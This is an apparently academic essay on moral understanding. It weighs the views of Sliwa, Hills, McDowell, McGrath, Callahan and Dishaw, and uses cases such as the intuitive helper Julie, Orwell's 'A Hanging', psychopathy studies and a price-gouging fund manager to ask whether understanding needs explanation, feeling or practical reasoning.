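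Sliwa thinks some questions can be answered only by careful reflection, such as how many refugees a community should accept, or whether the only dose of an untested Ebola drug should go to an American volunteer or to the local doctor. If Julie is as bad at abstract cases as Sliwa suggests, she may do badly with these questions too, and by Sliwa's own standard that would limit Julie's understanding.

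A sceptic might wonder whether Sliwa has explained understanding or only renamed reliability. Imagine a woman whose ear itches whenever she is about to do something wrong. The itch has never misled her, and she has learned to trust it. She reliably knows which of her acts would be wrong, but few people would say she has much moral understanding.

Sliwa can explain why not. Moral knowledge includes knowing why something is wrong, and the woman never learns that from the itch. Sliwa also treats knowledge as a state of the whole person, who must have some access to what she knows and be able to use it to guide her actions. The woman has access only to a verdict, so she has at most a small part of the capacity.

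But then Sliwa needs to show that Julie is different, even though all Julie can say is that helping is the right thing to do. Julie responds to the relevant features, but so might whatever causes the itch. The difference must be that Julie is aware of these features herself. She notices that a neighbour is lonely and sees this as a reason to visit. It would be good evidence of this awareness if she stayed away when the neighbour wanted to be alone, or asked about his family before deciding what to do. But this is largely evidence that she can judge similar cases, an ability Hills counts as part of grasp. Sliwa says that Julie can do these things because of what she knows, while Hills says that understanding is being able to do them. Julie's case doesn't help to decide between them, because she can't tell anyone what she knows.

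Sara has a record of giving good advice, and Riaz thinks the best explanation is that she knows why acts are wrong, not just that she has true beliefs about which ones are. This assumes, as Riaz admits, that there are moral experts and that people can sometimes verify their success. Verifying success can be difficult even in art, where scholars went on arguing about whether the Getty statue was a forgery. A record of correct verdicts also isn't enough, because the woman with the itch could have one. It would be better evidence if Sara's advice changed in the right way when small details of a case changed.

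Sliwa specifies who has moral understanding but deliberately leaves open what produces it, since she thinks the mechanisms vary from person to person. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how the eye works can still correctly define colour vision as the ability to learn the colours of things by sight.

### Seeing what a situation requires

The comparison with vision is much older than Sliwa's article. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person who closely resembles Julie and whom others can rely on to act kindly when the situation requires it. His reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so he must be aware that it does, unlike a lioness who defends her cubs from blind instinct. McDowell calls this awareness a reliable sensitivity, "a sort of perceptual capacity", and counts what it delivers as knowledge. The kind person need not have the concept of kindness,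 and may think of what he does simply as "the thing to do", which is almost exactly what Julie says.

McDowell also gives a reason not to expect too much from explanations. He thinks no set of rules can capture a mature moral outlook, because however careful the rules are, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. He also denies that good judgement must follow some rule that nobody has managed to write down, and he supports this with an example from Wittgenstein. A man adding two each time is correct up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and thinks he is going on in the same way. Nothing he had written earlier ruled this out. So even in arithmetic, people depend on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

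If McDowell is right, Mary's explanations run out as well. She can tell Eleanor that farming is cruel and describe the cages, but if Eleanor remains unmoved, Mary may eventually have nothing left to say except "Don't you see?" She can say much more than Julie before reaching this point. But the ability to judge similar cases depends on seeing which cases are similar, and no explanation fully provides that. McDowell still thinks a skilful description can bring someone to see a case in the right way, though it doesn't compel agreement as a proof would. Julie's questions about the reunion work in much the same way.

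McDowell's view is more demanding than Sliwa's in one respect. When a friend is in trouble, his virtuous person sees that as the fact that matters, and the attractions of a party that evening no longer count as reasons to stay away. In his view, someone who notices the same trouble but goes to the party does not fully share this perception, because desire has clouded it. On Sliwa's account, both people could know equally well what they should do.

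McDowell takes much of this from Aristotle, who compares the perception involved in practical wisdom to seeing that a figure is a triangle. Aristotle thinks experience can matter more than general knowledge. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make people healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He also advises people to heed what older, experienced people say, even without proof, because "experience has given them an eye". This could be used to defend Riaz's Sara. But Aristotle also describes practical wisdom as a reasoned state and says that good deliberation involves reasoning, so philosophers who think that virtue requires the ability to explain oneself can cite him too.

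Hills (2024), in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, considers whether moral understanding is just moral perception. She finds the idea promising because it seems to explain what is distinctively valuable about moral understanding, but concludes that it faces a difficult dilemma. She still thinks moral vision may play some role.

It is also hard to say what Julie perceives. Some philosophers think virtuous people can literally perceive that an act is wrong. But if that is all Julie perceives, she learns that the act is wrong but not why, much like the woman with the itch. Others hold that virtuous people perceive the same ordinary facts as everyone else but attend to the right ones. This explains why Julie notices the lonely neighbour, but a skilled bully also notices who is lonely. To understand, Julie must see the loneliness as a reason to help, and calling this "seeing" leaves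 open whether it is a kind of knowledge or an ability.

### Whether Julie can be a moral exemplar

Croce uses Julie to question Linda Zagzebski's theory of moral exemplars, exceptionally good people whom others admire and want to imitate. Zagzebski says one advantage of her theory is that it is neutral about the relative importance of reasoning and emotion in moral behaviour. Croce argues that she can't be neutral about whether virtue requires the ability to explain, because the answer determines who counts as an exemplar.

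If full virtue requires being able to explain oneself and exemplars must be fully virtuous, Julie is not an exemplar, although people have every reason to admire and imitate her. Counting partly virtuous people as exemplars would avoid this result, but it fits badly with the idea that exemplars are exceptionally good. Croce thinks it is more natural to say that Julie is exceptionally virtuous even though she can't explain herself, and concludes that Zagzebski's theory fits best with the view that virtue doesn't require this ability.

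Croce links this view to another, that a person can have one virtue without having them all. Many philosophers hold both, but McDowell accepts only the first. He thinks a truly kind person must be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, and so must also be fair. On his view, Julie could have every virtue and still be unable to explain her reasons.

Croce adds that people admire exemplars mostly for what they do, not for how they explain it. This is true of Julie, but it doesn't settle what her admirers learn from her. A child who spends years around her may learn to notice lonely neighbours unprompted, or may learn only to visit the ones Julie visits.

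## Orwell at an execution, and what experience and feeling add

Julie's friends may need years to learn what she notices, but a person can also learn in a moment what matters. Orwell, in *A Hanging* (1931), describes an execution in Burma, where he had served in the British colonial police. He was walking behind the condemned man, about forty yards from the gallows, when the man stepped slightly aside to avoid a puddle, even though guards were gripping him by the shoulders. Until then, Orwell writes, he had never realised "what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man". He thought of the man's nails, which would still be growing as the man fell, and of his brain, which could still reason about puddles.

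In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa uses this passage against the view that people come to understand moral matters only by reasoning. Orwell says he saw that hanging is wrong, rather than working it out.

Orwell does not say what he had thought about hanging before. Suppose he already believed it was wrong, could explain that it kills someone who would otherwise have gone on living, and could apply this explanation to firing squads and the guillotine. He would then have had all six abilities on Hills's list before he saw the prisoner step around the puddle. Yet it is hard to believe he gained nothing from seeing it.

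The scene may be partly invented. Orwell called it a story, and Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of George Orwell's 'A Hanging'* (2021) reports the critic James Wood's suggestion that the puddle detail comes from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, where a man facing a firing squad adjusts his blindfold because the knot hurts. The example still works if part of it is invented, since the question is what someone in the narrator's position would gain. But that possibility suggests that a person might gain it by reading or imagining.

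The table lists the main candidates. Reductionists can easily accept new knowledge of either kind, but new abilities or feelings may be harder for them to explain.

| What Orwell might have gained | What this would mean in his case |
|---|---|
| Richer knowledge of what makes hanging wrong | He knows in more detail what a hanging destroys |
| Knowledge of what it is like to be the victim | He knows something of what the walk is like for the prisoner |
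| Abilities to imagine and recognise | He can picture other killings better, and notices similar signs of life in other people |
| Felt appreciation | Something that he had only believed now horrifies him |

### More detail, or the same facts seen together

Sliwa thinks first-hand experience gives people a richer conception of the features that make an act wrong. She compares hearing that a patch of colour is red with looking at it, which also reveals the exact shade. Similarly, someone who visits a prison sees the many large and small ways in which it dehumanises people. Detailed descriptions can narrow the gap, but Sliwa doubts they can match the richness of perception.

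This works well for the prison visitor but less well for Orwell, because he already knew that people avoid puddles and that a healthy man's nails keep growing. He learned some new details, such as the colour of the gravel, but they have nothing to do with why hanging is wrong.

Sliwa could reply that Orwell already knew the important facts separately and had now learned how they fitted together. A man with two minutes to live was still keeping his feet dry, as anyone would. This does bear on what is wrong with killing him, but seeing how facts fit together is much of what nonreductionists mean by grasp. If it is just one more piece of knowledge, a colleague could have given it to Orwell the day before by remarking that condemned men still step round puddles, and Orwell would probably have believed him and thought no more about it.

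Readers of Orwell's essay don't see the execution, but they can learn from the essay what the colleague's remark would not have taught them, so the contrast is not simply between seeing and being told. One difference is that the essay makes them think about a particular man. *On Moral Understanding* draws on the philosopher Peter Winch to argue that moral understanding must include a conception of other people that reflects their individuality. On this view, Orwell had previously thought about condemned men in general, and at the puddle he came to see this man as an individual.

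### What it is like, and what a person can do afterwards

Some acts are wrong partly because of what they are like for the victim. Sliwa mentions the shame of a survivor of sexual assault and the isolation of someone living with domestic violence. She thinks it plausible that nobody can fully appreciate these without a similar experience, though testimony and imagination can help people understand much of what they are like. But Orwell was one of the prisoner's escorts, so anything he learned about what the walk was like for the prisoner must have come from imagining it.

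Sliwa also borrows an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone who has tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can remember, imagine and recognise the taste. Lewis thought that knowing what an experience is like consists in having such abilities. Sliwa doesn't go that far, but she thinks people gain similar abilities from experiencing poverty or injustice. A woman who has worked in a hostile office may be quicker to recognise harassment of herself or others, even if she can't explain what is wrong with a particular remark. She can tell what is right in more situations than before, so on Sliwa's account her capacity for moral understanding has grown.

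Orwell's later life offers a possible example. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, he recalls having a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not fire, partly because that detail made the man so obviously a fellow creature. Someone who had learned from seeing a condemned prisoner step around a puddle might well be quicker to notice such a detail.

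Hills's list does not quite cover this ability. It includes drawing the right conclusion about a similar case from information about that case, but a person must first notice the relevant information. Hills could add noticing, since she is open to adding abilities. Sliwa faces a different difficulty, because better noticing explains how Orwell could acquire more moral knowledge later, but if he already knew that this hanging was wrong and why, it does not explain what he came to understand about it.

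One morning was also unlikely to improve Orwell's judgement much. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, distinguishes two senses of "experience". One is the practice a babysitter lists on her résumé, which tends to make people better at things. The other is a passing impression, such as a visual experience, that presents the world as being a certain way and can directly justify a belief. The woman in the hostile office has a lot of experience in the résumé sense, while Orwell had a single impression.

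More experience doesn't always improve moral understanding. Sliwa notes that some experiences leave people numb or cynical, which reduces their capacity for it. In Orwell's essay, the superintendent of the jail is mainly irritated that the hanging is running late.

### Whether Orwell saw the wrongness

When Orwell writes that he saw the "unspeakable wrongness" of the execution, he may mean that his experience presented the wrongness to him, much as it presented the yellow of the gravel. Or he may mean that the experience drew his attention to ordinary facts, and that he then judged the execution to be wrong.

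McGrath's account does not depend on experience having moral content. She imagines someone who sees a frustrated parent strike a child in a car park and immediately judges the act cruel. The act has the look of a cruel act, at least to someone with the right moral education. But the visual experience itself need not present the act as cruel, and cruelty may first appear in the judgement.

In McGrath's account, feeling directs attention, as when children as young as fifteen months react with surprise to behaviour that seems wrong in some way and look longer at it. Feeling can also help a person get from what she sees to a moral judgement. A sense that something was off might have kept Orwell's attention on the man's small step and then helped him see it as a sign of what the hanging would destroy.

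McGrath nevertheless thinks that feeling gives people a privileged kind of access to what matters morally. A person can learn from a friend that a pretzel is salty, but tasting it is the privileged way to find out. McGrath compares this with a well-known thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has read everything about colour but has never seen red because she has lived in a black-and-white room. McGrath's moral counterpart to Mary is Maria von Herbert, who studied Kant's moral philosophy closely and wrote to him, "I feel that a vast emptiness extends inside me". McGrath stipulates that Maria understands what morality requires and why. But nothing strikes Maria as mattering, so McGrath thinks she lacks something epistemic as well as emotional.

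This helps with the version of the case in which Orwell already knew why hanging was wrong. He could have gained a better kind of access to what he knew, as a person does when she tastes a pretzel after hearing that it is salty. But she also learns how salty it is. If Orwell learned something similar, it was probably how much the man's death mattered, and a reductionist can call that knowledge too.

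McGrath does not think that feeling is essential to making justified moral judgements. She discusses an example from James Hutton in which Fred thinks slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness, until he watches *Roots*, a television drama about slavery. Barney, who cannot feel emotion, watches it too and does not change his mind. Wilma reads the book, feels what Fred felt and changes her mind. Hutton concludes that moral experiences are emotions and not perceptions, since Wilma saw no slavery.

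McGrath replies that people can also learn that Hester wears a scarlet letter by reading *The Scarlet Letter*, and this doesn't show that experiences of colour aren't visual. People can reach the same belief in different ways, so even if emotion changed Fred's mind, Barney might have reached the same conclusion by argument.

### Understanding that includes being moved

Laura Callahan makes feeling more central in *Moral Testimony: A Re-Conceived Understanding Explanation*, where she argues that moral understanding includes emotional and motivational engagement. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* (2025) defends a related view and describes her account as requiring, among other things, belief and "fitting affective/motivational responses". On Callahan's account, Eleanor could learn to judge every kind of fish and farm correctly and still not fully understand why eating meat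 is wrong. She would also have to be troubled by the cruelty and feel some inclination to stop eating meat.

Callahan uses this account to explain why relying on moral testimony seems problematic. Her explanation depends on two claims. The first is that people who defer have less incentive to acquire this richer understanding. Eleanor, for example, may see no need to visit a farm once she has Mary's answer. The second is that such understanding matters especially in morality, which would explain why people don't mind deferring about train times.

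Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, rejects this explanation. She argues that Callahan has not adequately shown that deference reduces the incentive, and she disputes that this kind of understanding is distinctively important in morality. It is easy to think of cases that support her doubts. Mary's answer might upset Eleanor enough that she visits a farm, which she would never have done otherwise. Someone who can analyse a piece of music but is never moved by it also seems to be missing something important, though not morally. Slome also suggests a more promising way for Callahan to explain the problem, so her objections concern the argument about testimony more than the idea that understanding involves feeling.

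Guy Fletcher's *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling* also explains the unease about deference by appealing to emotion. Fletcher suggests that people can easily acquire a moral belief by taking someone's word for it, but not the moral sentiments that normally go with it. This explanation works even if those sentiments are not part of understanding, because a person who defers might understand perfectly well and still lack a feeling that a good person would have.

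*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* reports that Errol Lord recognises "appreciative knowledge", which allows a person to respond with the full range of fitting feelings and inclinations. Lord thinks someone can have this knowledge without understanding, because understanding requires intellectual skills that appreciation does not.

For Callahan, Orwell's understanding was incomplete until the killing moved him. Fletcher and Lord can say that he already understood why hanging was wrong and that he gained something other than understanding. How people use the word "understanding" doesn't settle the disagreement, because they say both that someone "understands but doesn't care" and that someone who doesn't care "doesn't really understand".

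### The case for emotional grasp

*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* argues that feeling is a central part of grasp itself. It starts with a dilemma for Hills about Eleanor's friend Mary. Mary still understands why eating meat is wrong while she is asleep, but her understanding is dormant. It becomes active when she discusses the subject with Eleanor. The six abilities cannot be her active understanding, because she also has them while she sleeps. If they are her dormant understanding, it should become active only when she uses one of them. But the paper holds that her understanding would also be active if she simply reflected that eating meat is wrong, without explaining anything or drawing any conclusion.

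Hills has a reasonable reply. If Mary is only repeating the sentence to herself, it isn't obvious that she is actively understanding anything. But if she is thinking about how the cruelty makes eating meat wrong, she is using one of the six abilities, even if silently.

The paper's own account begins with an example about size. Someone may know that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth but not really take it in until she sees a football next to an apple seed. On this account, emotions help people take in particular moral facts in the same way. A person grasps that a certain lie was wrong to the extent that she has an appropriate emotional experience of its wrongness, such as guilt if she told it. The emotion must fit its object and have the right strength. A victim of gross injustice who felt only slightly frustrated would not fully grasp what had happened to her. While Mary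 is asleep, she still has a disposition to feel shock and anger at what happens on farms.

Nobody can have feelings about every lie, so general principles need a different account. The paper compares grasping them to grasping a truth of geometry. A schoolgirl who always cuts straight across the bend in a running course grasps that this shortens the route, even if she has never put it into words. Similarly, someone grasps that lying is wrong if she is disposed to respond appropriately to the lies she becomes aware of, including those that are exceptions to the principle. She would be angry about a spouse's secret affair but delighted if a supposed trip to the shops turned out to be a night at the opera.

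The paper's most striking evidence is that many people know the Holocaust was atrocious but feel they cannot grasp just how atrocious it was. The emotional account explains this well, since no one could feel as strongly as the events deserve. The paper argues that understanding should be easy on Hills's account, because anyone who knows about the camps can explain what made the Holocaust atrocious and draw the same conclusion about other genocides.

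But understanding why something was atrocious is different from grasping how atrocious it was, and Hills's list concerns only the first. An astronomer can understand why the sun is so large and still be unable to picture its size. Sliwa also has an explanation, that nobody can know more than a tiny part of what millions of people suffered. So the example does not show that the limit is on feeling rather than knowledge.

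Feeling is also not enough to grasp a moral reason. Suppose a drug makes Eleanor feel the right amount of dismay whenever she thinks about factory farms. She may still have no idea what to say about fish. The paper can allow for this, since it treats feeling as one central component of moral understanding and accepts that reasoning abilities may be necessary too.

It is harder to say whether feeling is necessary. A vet who inspects farms every week may no longer be disposed to feel shocked, but she may notice suffering that Mary would miss and judge new cases better than Mary. If she also began to tolerate conditions she would once have reported, that would be a reason to think her grasp had weakened, but her calm alone would not be.

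### People who feel less

If feeling is part of grasping moral reasons, people who feel much less should understand them less. Researchers have often looked at psychopathy, which involves shallow emotions, little remorse, and impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

One common task compares moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, with conventional rules, such as the rule against talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that if the teacher allowed both, talking would be fine but hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this kind of task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals in England. The psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of rule. Unexpectedly, they treated breaking either kind as wrong even with permission, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression. They were also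 less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

In *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*, Quigley (2015) argues from findings like these that psychopaths tend not to understand that rules against harming people exist to protect people's welfare. He thinks this probably results from emotional impairments early in life. If he is right, many psychopaths know that hitting people is wrong but have a poor understanding of why.

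Later studies found smaller differences or none. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reported on 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. In their version of the task, the prisoners had to choose which acts were moral wrongs, so they could not make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to people's moral reasoning and their answers to moral dilemmas, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

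These results count against the idea that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. They are weaker evidence about moral understanding, since a person could sort acts correctly just by remembering which ones other people condemn. People's explanations of their reasons are better evidence, but Blair's study included only twenty people. High psychopathy scores also do not mean that someone has no feelings, and they partly reflect antisocial behaviour. So even a firm finding that psychopathy makes no difference would not show that people could understand morality without any feeling.

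Jeannette Kennett's work on people with Asperger's syndrome, which Sliwa cites, is also an imperfect test, because people can have difficulty reading others' feelings and still care about them. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) concludes from the broader scientific literature that reasoning has a foundational role in moral thought, and thinks moral psychologists have recently overemphasized emotion.

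### Cause, part or evidence

Feeling might cause grasp without being part of it. Orwell's horror might have made him pay attention to the man, and he could have kept what he learned after the horror faded. But if the horror was part of his grasp, he lost some of that grasp when he could no longer feel the horror. Or the horror might only have been evidence that he had taken in what he was seeing, as a wince is evidence that someone has touched a hot pan.

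Some evidence from brain damage fits the first possibility. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were sixteen months old. Like people who suffer such damage as adults, they behaved badly towards others and had abnormal bodily responses to punishment. Unlike most of them, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. We would expect this difference if children need emotional responses to learn what matters, but adults who lose those responses can keep much of what they have learned. However, the study described only two people, and the damage may have affected more than their emotions.

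Quigley also argues that caring explains better than empathy how people come to see others as mattering. He defines empathy as feeling what one takes another person to be feeling, and caring as feeling emotions, for someone's sake, that match how well or badly things are going for them. Orwell's case fits this, because the prisoner was walking steadily when he avoided the puddle, and Orwell was horrified at what was about to happen to the man, whatever he was feeling.

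The idea that feeling is only evidence can explain an intuition that *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* relies on. If someone says she is experiencing her own act as wrong but feels no guilt, other people will doubt her. They would have reason to doubt her even if guilt were only a normal effect of seeing that one has done wrong, just as they would doubt someone who claimed to have touched a hot pan but hadn't flinched.

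Feeling is most plausibly part of grasping how much something matters. It is harder to see why someone would need to feel anything to understand why it matters, if she can still notice the relevant facts and judge new cases. Orwell's essay ends with the officials and warders, Orwell among them, laughing loudly and drinking whisky together about a hundred yards from the dead man. If understanding requires feeling horror at the time, Orwell had already stopped understanding what they had done. Defenders of the emotional view can reply that he was still disposed to feel horror, and that people who have just watched a hanging may laugh so loudly because they are trying not to feel it.

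## The fund manager who knows why his plan is wrong and sees no reason to stop

A vet who no longer feels shock at a cruel farm may still report it, because she counts the cruelty as a reason to act. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who doesn't count such things as reasons. The manager is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising the price to make a huge profit. He accepts that this would be wrong, and he can explain why. He couldn't justify the new price to people who could no longer afford the medicine, because they could reasonably reject any principle that let someone profit in this way at the expense of their health. But he doesn't see why he should have to justify anything to them. He thinks he should do whatever makes the most money, so he buys the rights and raises the price.

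The manager's explanation follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of wrongness, and Dishaw stipulates that the manager understands perfectly why the plan is wrong. He can give the explanation in his own words and say whether, and why, each of a wide range of slightly different plans would be wrong. He therefore seems to have all six abilities on Hills's list. Unlike Eleanor, who couldn't say whether her reason against eating meat applied to fish, he could easily say whether his explanation applied to another drug or a smaller price rise.

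Dishaw thinks the manager still lacks an important kind of moral understanding. He can reason from the plan's wrongness back to what makes it wrong, but not forward to what he should do. This "should" concerns what the reasons favour overall, as in "We should order Thai food tonight", and isn't specifically moral. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Dishaw holds that an act's wrongness is a strong and often decisive normative reason against it, so the manager makes a mistake when he gives it no weight.

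People can fail in the same way with non-moral facts. Dishaw imagines Nutro, a selfish nutritionist whose partner is ill because she ate undercooked chicken. Nutro can explain in great detail how the chicken made her ill, but he doesn't treat her illness as a reason to look after her.

The manager is a problem for both Hills and Sliwa, because they treat moral understanding as understanding why. Dishaw could be right about him even if all understanding is knowledge.

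### Bad motives and bad inferences

Dishaw thinks the manager makes a cognitive mistake as well as having bad motives, so he rejects the obvious reply that the manager understands but doesn't care. To separate the two faults, Dishaw describes a second manager who has only the bad motives. This man realises that raising the price would be wrong and concludes that he shouldn't do it. He does it anyway, perhaps because he can't resist the money, or because a devastating break-up has left him wanting to do exactly what he believes he shouldn't.

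Both men believe that raising the price would be wrong, and both raise it, but only the weak-willed one concludes from this belief that he shouldn't. Since they differ in what they believe, the first manager's fault can't lie only in his motives. Laura Callahan takes similar cases to show that moral understanding has a motivational component, but Dishaw thinks the weak-willed man understands how the wrongness of his plan bears on what to do.

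In practice it might be hard to tell the two men apart. People who badly want something often persuade themselves that there is nothing against it, so greed may have caused the first manager's mistaken belief. But greed would only explain how he came to misunderstand.

It is less clear that his mistake is a moral one. An engineer might be able to explain exactly why a bridge is unsafe but see no reason not to drive a coach full of children across it. We would not fault her engineering, but we might wonder whether she knew what "unsafe" meant. Someone could also ask whether the manager knows what "wrong" means.

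### Whether he has the concept of wrongness

Dishaw thinks wrongness arguably, by its nature, gives people reasons not to act. If so, the manager doesn't fully understand what wrongness is. An objector can say that he therefore can't understand why his plan is wrong, which would let philosophers keep the usual description of moral understanding.

Dishaw replies that this objection relies on too strict a principle, that nobody can understand why a thing has a property without understanding what it is to have that property. In Dishaw's counterexample, Noor mistakenly thinks that a bachelor is either an unmarried man or a man who hasn't talked to his spouse for more than a month. She knows that her brother is irascible and selfish and plays video games all day, so she understands why he is unmarried. She also correctly takes being unmarried to be what makes him a bachelor, so she understands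 why he is a bachelor even though she is wrong about what a bachelor is.

Sometimes a gap in knowledge does prevent understanding. Suppose Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, Alice can understand why she did. But if Zoe only wanted the prestige of being a doctor, Alice can't, because the fact she doesn't know is part of the explanation. Dishaw compares the manager to Alice in the first case. The manager doesn't realise that wrongness is a decisive reason against acting, but he can still understand why his plan is wrong, because that fact isn't part of what makes it wrong.

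This reply depends on what wrongness is. Suppose wrongness consists in there being decisive reasons of a certain kind against an act. To explain why the plan is wrong, the manager would then have to explain why the patients' need for the medicine gives him a decisive reason not to go ahead. He can't do that if he thinks it gives him no reason at all, so he would be like Alice in the second version. Dishaw avoids this result by having the manager think that wrongness consists in being unjustifiable to others.

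According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, the philosopher Michael Smith holds that judgements about right action are judgements about normative reasons. If so, someone who sees no reason against the plan hasn't really judged it wrong.

### Whether an amoralist makes moral judgements

In philosophy, an amoralist is someone who seems to make moral judgements but feels no motivation to act on them. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with some motivation, at least in a rational person. Externalists hold that the connection depends on further facts about people's psychology.

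Smith, an internalist, argues in *The Moral Problem* that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. His view allows for people who are weak-willed or too depressed to act on what they sincerely believe, but not for a rational person who is merely indifferent. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, quotes Smith's view that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail". R. M. Hare thought that they use moral words only in inverted commas, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong" because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

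David Brink, an externalist, thinks amoralists are possible. In his view, whether a moral judgement motivates someone depends on the content of the judgement and on the person's attitudes and desires. Most people probably have some desire to do what they think morality requires, for example because sympathy is a deep part of human nature, but this is a fact about people and not about the concept of morality.

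Smith's main argument is about people who change their moral views. Suppose a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is good and strong-willed. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by giving good people a general desire to do whatever is right, from which their other moral motives derive. He calls this desire a fetish, because good people care directly about justice and the welfare of those they love. Externalists answer that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her family. This seems correct, so Smith's argument is inconclusive.

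The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to, then decides she has done enough. She isn't depressed and still thinks she ought to help, but the thought no longer moves her. It is hard to believe she has lost the concept of moral obligation, so some internalists require only that related judgements, such as her earlier ones, came with motivation. Others require this only of her community's judgements. On either version, the fund manager might also count as making a real moral judgement.

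Sigrún Svavarsdóttir uses the example of a man called Patrick to shift the burden of proof onto internalists. Patrick readily agrees that he has a moral obligation to help a politically persecuted stranger. He could help with almost no sacrifice, but he can't be bothered. Svavarsdóttir says that internalists must rule out in advance that Patrick's judgement is sincere but doesn't motivate him at all. Bromwich responds with Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who accepts the obligation and helps. Externalists must rule out in advance that her judgement necessarily came with motivation, and neither case settles the matter.

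The dispute over amoralists is mainly about whether moral judgements motivate people. Dishaw asks whether someone who makes a moral judgement draws the right conclusion from it. The table shows the difference.

| Person | Judges that the conduct is wrong | Concludes that he or she shouldn't do it | Has some motivation to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund manager | Yes | No | No |
| The weak-willed manager | Yes | Yes | Too little to stop him, or none |
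| Patrick, who doesn't help the stranger | He agrees that it is | The story doesn't say | No |
| The aid worker after twenty years | Yes | The story doesn't say | No |
| The unrepentant criminal | Only in the sense that others call it wrong | No | No |

To defend the top row, Dishaw must show, against Smith, that the manager really does judge his plan to be wrong and, against Brink, that its wrongness gives him a reason to stop. Shankar explains in *Moral Motivation and the Externalist Challenge* that Brink thinks moral demands can lack rational authority, because rational action advances the agent's own interests and impartial morality sometimes doesn't. If so, the manager may be ruthless without being mistaken, since he can't fail to understand a reason he doesn't have.

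In his brief answer to Brink, Dishaw takes it to be a defining feature of morality that right and wrong, along with people and their rights and interests, give everyone strong reasons. Many philosophers would agree, but readers who share Brink's view of rationality will not think the manager has misunderstood anything.

He poses a stronger challenge to Smith. Russ Shafer-Landau has argued that someone can judge an act right without judging that she has any reason to do it. She may never have thought about how the two are connected, or she may be mistaken about it. For example, a student might read a book and come to believe that the only reasons anyone has are selfish ones. She would still know that stealing her flatmate's savings is wrong, because adopting a bad theory of reasons wouldn't make her lose the concept of wrongness.

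In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still finds it plausible that moral judgements and motivation are necessarily connected in some way. But he no longer thinks that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently must be wrong about the concepts they themselves use, since ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he had supposed. The manager could then have a genuine concept of wrongness, even if it isn't the one Smith analyses.

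### Having a concept and using a reason

Conceptual grasp is understanding what wrongness is, at least well enough to use the word and to think that an act is wrong. Practical grasp is understanding how a particular consideration bears on what to do. The manager's critics think he lacks conceptual grasp, while Dishaw thinks he has enough of it but lacks practical grasp.

Bromwich argues that disputes about amoralists remain unresolved because the two sides have different standards for what counts as grasping a concept. Externalists assume that people understand a moral concept if they apply it to the right things. Internalists think that understanding a moral judgement also involves being motivated by it. Bromwich uses an example from Tyler Burge to show that the externalist standard is too low, without trying to prove the internalist one. Albert reliably applies the word "sofa" to the right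 things, but he doesn't understand what a sofa is. He has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, that most of them would collapse under any real weight, and that many people's memories of sitting on them are delusions.

This example also helps Dishaw, because Albert is wrong about sofas, and he couldn't be if his thoughts weren't about sofas. Similarly, the manager understands wrongness well enough to judge that his plan is wrong, but not well enough to avoid mistakes about what follows from that. Bromwich does not claim that amoralists in general have strange theories, but the manager has one, which makes him more like Albert than Patrick is.

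Even if nothing else is wrong with the fund manager, practical grasp does not seem to be just a more complete conceptual grasp, because a person can have either without the other. A small child may let go of a cat's tail because she sees that it hurts. She treats the cat's pain as a reason, even if she does not yet have the concept of wrongness. An adult may know exactly what wrongness is and still ignore a fact that should affect his decision, as one of Dishaw's next characters does.

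### Right considerations and a wrong verdict

The manager reaches the right moral verdict but doesn't act on it. Dishaw also describes people who weigh the right considerations and reach the wrong verdict. In one case, Anna, a journalist, is about to report from a dangerous conflict zone. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but she can't keep it from them without lying. She thinks carefully and decides that the right thing to do is hide it from them. Dishaw stipulates that she is mistaken and ought to tell them. He takes the example from Sliwa, who used it to defend moral testimony.

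The usual description of moral understanding doesn't cover what Anna understands. She can't understand, even partly, why lying is the right thing to do, because it isn't. Nor does she understand why telling the truth is right, since she doesn't believe that it is. Yet she knows that lying to her parents counts against her plan and that their worry counts in favour of it. Dishaw concludes that she has a partial moral understanding of her situation that doesn't consist of understanding why any verdict about it is true.

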